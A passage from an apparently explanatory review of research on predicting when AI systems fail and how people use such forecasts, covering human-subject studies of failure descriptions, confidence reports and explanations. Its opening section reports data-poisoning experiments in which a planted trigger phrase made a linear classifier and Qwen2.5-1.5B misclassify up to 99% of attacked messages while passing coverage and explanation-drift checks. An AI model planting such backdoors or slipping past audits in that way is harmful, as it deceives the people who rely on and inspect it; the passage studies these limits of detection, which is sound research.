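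They tried this on about 30,000 messages from Telegram channels that report on the war in Ukraine. A linear model trained on January's messages predicted which messages people would forward widely. Only four of the 25 combinations of month and training set size passed both checks: January and February, with 2,400 or 4,000 training messages. Coverage fell in later months, and explanation drift rose with fewer training messages. The team concludes that each check catches failures that the other misses. But for a given amount of data, drift was the same in every month, presumably because the experiment was designed to take the weights from a model trained only in January, so they could not change.

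They then planted a rare phrase in some of the widely forwarded training messages and later added it to messages that few people had forwarded. An attack succeeds if the model predicts that such a message will spread:

| Share of widely forwarded messages with the phrase | Test accuracy | Coverage | Explanation drift | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 90% | 0.10 | 28% |
| 15% | 75% | 89% | 0.11 | 66% |
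| 35% | 79% | 90% | 0.12 | 77% |
| 80% | 89% | 90% | 0.18 | 88% |

Coverage did not change, and accuracy improved because the test messages also contained the phrase, which made them easier to classify. Only the explanation drift grew with the attack, but it never reached the limit of 0.20, so the model would have passed both checks even when 88% of the attacks succeeded. A harmless model trained on 300 messages had a drift of 0.33 and would have failed. At this limit, the drift check therefore can't distinguish an attack from a shortage of data.

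The test on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went worse. When 20% of one class of its training messages contained a trigger phrase, 99% of attacks succeeded. Neither coverage on clean messages, which stayed at 88–90%, nor the explanations revealed the trigger. Shakhovska and colleagues had computed the explanations with Integrated Gradients on messages without the phrase, so the phrase had no influence to detect. They report this as a limit of their method and consider the explanation check most reliable for linear models and decision trees, whose structure software can read directly.

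They conclude that detecting this kind of failure requires access to a model's internals, and that a company that offers its model only as an online service would have to let in outside auditors. That follows if the tests are fixed in advance, but a tester who can choose new inputs can also find the sticker's effect without seeing any weights, by showing the model the same scene with and without it. The repeated runs that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend work the same way. A program can try each of 12 named features in turn, but camera images and text allow far too many possible stickers and phrases to try, so the tester needs some idea of what to look for or has to search the model's internals.

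## What people do when told the condition

A condition helps an operator only if it is true and the operator understands it and makes a better decision because of it. Most experiments with human participants measure only one or two of these three.

Naming a condition might help in three ways. An operator may learn when to rely on the machine and when to take over. An engineer may learn what to change, such as the lighting or the training data. Someone who doubts a prediction can challenge it by pointing out that the stated condition is absent or doesn't matter.

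### What a name adds to a confidence score

Suppose a detector is right on 95% of daytime images and 60% of night images, and 70% of the images were taken by day. A person working without the detector is right 80% of the time in either light. Always accepting the detector's answer gives an accuracy of 84.5%. Accepting it by day and ignoring it at night gives 90.5%.

A confidence score of 95% or 60% beside each image would allow the same choice. But people can see for themselves whether a scene is dark, and they can't check a score that way. They can also apply a named condition to new cases before any forecast exists, such as by planning to use the machine only in daylight. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) suggests that people can generalise from fewer examples when a tool behaves as they expected. If so, naming the condition should help most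 where a machine fails in ways people would not expect.

Telling people the correct condition can still lead to worse decisions. If the person in the example is right only 50% of the time at night, ignoring the detector at night lowers overall accuracy to 81.5%. Telling people the wrong condition can make them trust the machine where it fails. A plausible reason may also persuade people to agree with the machine whether it is right or wrong.

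### Descriptions that are true by design

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Each person labelled 30 items. In each task, one group worked alone, a second saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus notes on two kinds of items that the AI often got wrong. The notes resembled "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". MindfuL's statement about 80% accuracy in rain has a similar form.

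The notes were true because the team had fixed the AI's answers in advance. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 items of the first difficult kind and 1 of 5 of the second.

People who saw the notes were significantly more accurate than people working alone at spotting fake reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points) and identifying birds (by 0 to 16 points). The notes brought no significant gain for satellite images, which people already classified with about 90% accuracy. The notes did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the tasks compared with seeing only the AI's answers. With about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

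The notes helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the notes removed that disadvantage. The notes did not improve accuracy on the reviews they flagged, and people gained from the AI only on ordinary reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think that participants may not have known whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But a review is either real or fake, so participants who reversed the AI's answer on all ten flagged reviews would have been right about seven. They evidently didn't make full use of the notes.

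The team did not test understanding directly. The notes also appeared beside the affected items, so participants did not have to recognise the condition themselves, as they would have to in new cases. Participants' trust in the AI did not change significantly.

### People naming a slice

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked how often people draw the right conclusion from a discovered slice. They used Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, to find groups of everyday photographs in which a network often missed an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Fifteen computer-science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs and described where they thought the network did badly. A third of the groups were random errors.

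For each description, the team looked for a new sample of up to 40 matching photographs. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on this sample than on photographs of the same object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors, and only the difference between Domino's groups and the random errors was significant. Some samples had as few as 15 photographs, which gives a standard error of up to 13 points, so some descriptions were probably misjudged by chance.

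How well a description fitted the photographs did not predict whether it was correct. Of all descriptions of discovered groups, 61% were correct, compared with 60% of those that matched at least 15 of a group's 20 photographs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that because the software selects errors, it may show only the worst examples of a category the network usually handles well.

People also describe the same group differently. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the discovered groups and all different for 30%. Yet the students found discovered groups easier to describe than random errors, so a group that seems easy to describe may still be misleading. The experiment didn't test whether correct descriptions would have led to better decisions.

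### Rules that software learned

In an earlier study by Mozannar's team, only half of the participants accurately described the regions where a simulated AI did much better or worse than people, and those who did performed better on the task. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore had software write the descriptions. Their method has four steps:

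1. People do the task with and without an AI, and the software records their answers and when they accept the AI's.
2. The software searches an embedding for regions where a different habit would avoid errors. If people who ignore the AI make 30 errors on 100 images and the AI makes 18, the rule "use the AI here" gains 12.
3. A language model describes each region in words and revises the description using counterexamples.
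4. New participants learn the rules from examples before they start the task.

In the first test, people looked for traffic lights in blurred street photographs. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5. There were 50 people in each experimental group for the traffic lights, and each judged 20 photographs per condition. Some participants also saw recommendations to use or ignore the AI on the screen. These are the average accuracies:

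| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after learning the rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after learning from Domino's groups | 80.4% | – |
| Person with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, rules and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Learning the rules significantly improved accuracy on the traffic lights. Mozannar and colleagues argue that practice alone can't explain this, because a shorter lesson based on Domino's groups had no significant effect. But the two lessons' results differ by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so it is unclear whether the learned rules were better than Domino's groups.

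The evidence on whether the rules were true is mixed. A program that followed ten of them exactly made errors on 17.8% of unseen street photographs, fewer than people or the AI alone. But the team also simulated people and an AI with known strengths and weaknesses, and on street photographs the software identified the regions where they were strong or weak hardly better than chance, scoring 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rule can therefore help even if it doesn't match the real limits of a condition. The study did not measure how well participants understood the rules.

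The rules made no difference on the exam questions. One likely reason is that the AI was 20 points more accurate than people. Someone who correctly ignores the AI on a hard question still has to find the answer themselves.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons. They tested whether software could recover known weaknesses of GPT-3.5, and had a language model score each match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). Mozannar and colleagues' method averaged 2.4 for mathematics questions and 2.7 for health questions. Giving a language model all the wrongly answered questions and asking what they had in common averaged 4.5 and 3.5. So some of the rules in the earlier lesson were probably inexact.

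They then taught the same machine-written descriptions to 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends. Before and after the lesson, each person decided whether to use the AI on each of 20 questions. Eighteen of the 20 people became better at anticipating its errors. These decisions are a better measure of understanding than final answers, because people don't have to solve the questions themselves. However, the experiment had no control group and used the same questions both times.

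The improvement was uneven. Accuracy in anticipating errors rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Stringham and colleagues think people matched some questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that fitted none of the descriptions, so some of the gain may have come from a general change in people's willingness to use the AI.

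Even a perfect lesson can prevent only the errors that its conditions cover. In a set of school mathematics problems, there was only one skill on which GPT-4o got at least a third of its answers wrong, and that skill accounted for 11% of its errors.

### A robot's confidence without a reason

A confidence report can improve decisions even when it gives no reason. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, asked 155 online workers to guide a simulated robot across a cratered grid that was mostly hidden at first. They could steer the robot, let it drive itself or abandon the task. Before some tasks, workers saw a sentence rating the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, for example as "good" or "very bad". The rating came from 100 simulated runs. The sentence didn't explain the rating, so workers had no named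 condition to understand or check.

The robot fell into a crater significantly less often when people saw these reports than when they saw none, but people also abandoned more tasks. They did more of the steering themselves when the reported confidence was low. Their stated trust in the robot did not rise significantly. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* summarises similar experiments, in which supervisors of a simulated delivery robot completed more deliveries after receiving two kinds of confidence report.

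In the grid experiment, Conlon and colleagues gave some participants randomly chosen reports and found that people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. Even the genuine reports may have been wrong for participants whose robot made half of its moves at random, because the simulations behind the reports appear to have used the robot's normal driving program.

Researchers could test what naming the condition adds by giving one group a forecast of "60%", a second "60%, because it is dark", and a third the same forecast with a false reason. The third group would show how readily people follow a wrong explanation. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison.

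A report given before a task can also become outdated during it. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* presents software that repeats the assessment when the robot's measurements are unexpected. The paper includes only a small demonstration with a human supervisor.

### More agreement, not better judgement

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested explanations or signs of uncertainty rather than named failure conditions. They are still relevant because a forecast that comes with a reason may affect people in the same way.

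*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that combined several kinds of input. It measured appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice. This was 61.8% when people saw only the AI's overall advice, 63.1% when they also saw separate advice for each kind of input, 63.9% when they saw explanations instead of the separate advice, and 66.9% when they saw both. People improved because they agreed with the AI more often, not because they became better at recognising wrong advice. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who always agreed with it would have scored higher than any of the groups.

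*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that varied whether a language model's answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation or links to sources. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources or when the explanations contained contradictions. The summary also describes a 400-person experiment that tested a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced reliance on wrong answers in some cases, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they should not have, or after not relying on it when they should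 have.

More detail about uncertainty can also discourage people from checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with a language model more often without making them better at detecting its errors. When the display showed uncertainty about relations instead, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They seem to have relied on the displayed uncertainty rather than outside evidence.

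A clear display doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 24.6% of a set of reasoning problems alone and 53.5–60.5% with an AI's predictions. Adding explanations, heatmaps or predicted probabilities made no significant difference, although participants rated the probabilities clearer than the explanations.

### Knowing what to change

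The best evidence that a named condition helps people choose a remedy comes from robots that have already failed. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed 70 non-experts a simulated robot that stopped while moving objects in a kitchen. Each failure had one of six possible causes, such as an object being missing or hidden behind something else, and each cause required a different remedy. Participants first judged six failures without help, then 12 more with one of four types of explanation or none.

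One type of explanation gave only the failed action, such as "Robot could not find the object." Another also gave the condition that caused the failure, such as the object being hidden from view. Explanations that included the condition helped people identify the cause significantly more than explanations of the action alone or no explanation. They also helped people choose the remedy significantly more than no explanation did. The researchers had simulated each cause, so these explanations were true.

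Identifying the cause partly tested reading comprehension, since the explanation contained the answer. Choosing the remedy required one more step, so it is better evidence that the explanation was useful. But participants didn't have to carry out the repair. They also saw their score after each failure, which may have helped them learn.

Das and colleagues also trained a network to write the explanations. Ten versions of it averaged 82% accuracy in an unfamiliar office. A general language model, however, was usually wrong about why a classifier was unsure unless the language model had been trained on the task. In a second experiment with 41 people, the best version of the network helped them identify causes about as well as the researchers' own explanations did. Its benefit for choosing remedies narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

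Each of these failures had one definite cause and one matching remedy. A forecast such as "60%, mainly because of darkness" is harder to act on because darkness may be only one of several influences.

### Challenging a prediction

None of these experiments directly tests whether people can challenge a forecast that a machine will fail. The closest is an experiment on fact-checking by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 people eight claims each, with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents that participants could open on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and another read a justification of the verdict. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research:

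| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | Certainty score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People who received either explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, but the explanations made no significant difference to how often people used correct or wrong verdicts. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. People can also choose "more research" out of caution, without finding a mistake, so these figures don't show how often they understood what was wrong.

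One example shows how an explanation could help someone challenge an AI's judgment. The AI rejected the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build, but it was only 31% certain. The explanation attributed the low certainty partly to a phrase in a headline that agreed with the claim. But the full headline was a denial that a professor had said this. Someone who opens the document can see that the reason is poor and that the AI should have been more certain, which they couldn't tell from the number alone.

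Some participants reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations, but others found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing. It is also unclear how well the explanations matched the model's actual reasons. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that the method used to produce them reflects a model's uncertainty more faithfully than asking the model to explain itself. That comparison doesn't establish how faithful the explanations are, and the team also edited some of them by hand. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable, persuasive explanation can give people unjustified confidence if it doesn't match the model's actual process.

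People checked the evidence when it was close at hand. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10–28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources. A performance predictor could show the past images that a forecast is based on, including some where the named condition was present and the machine still succeeded.
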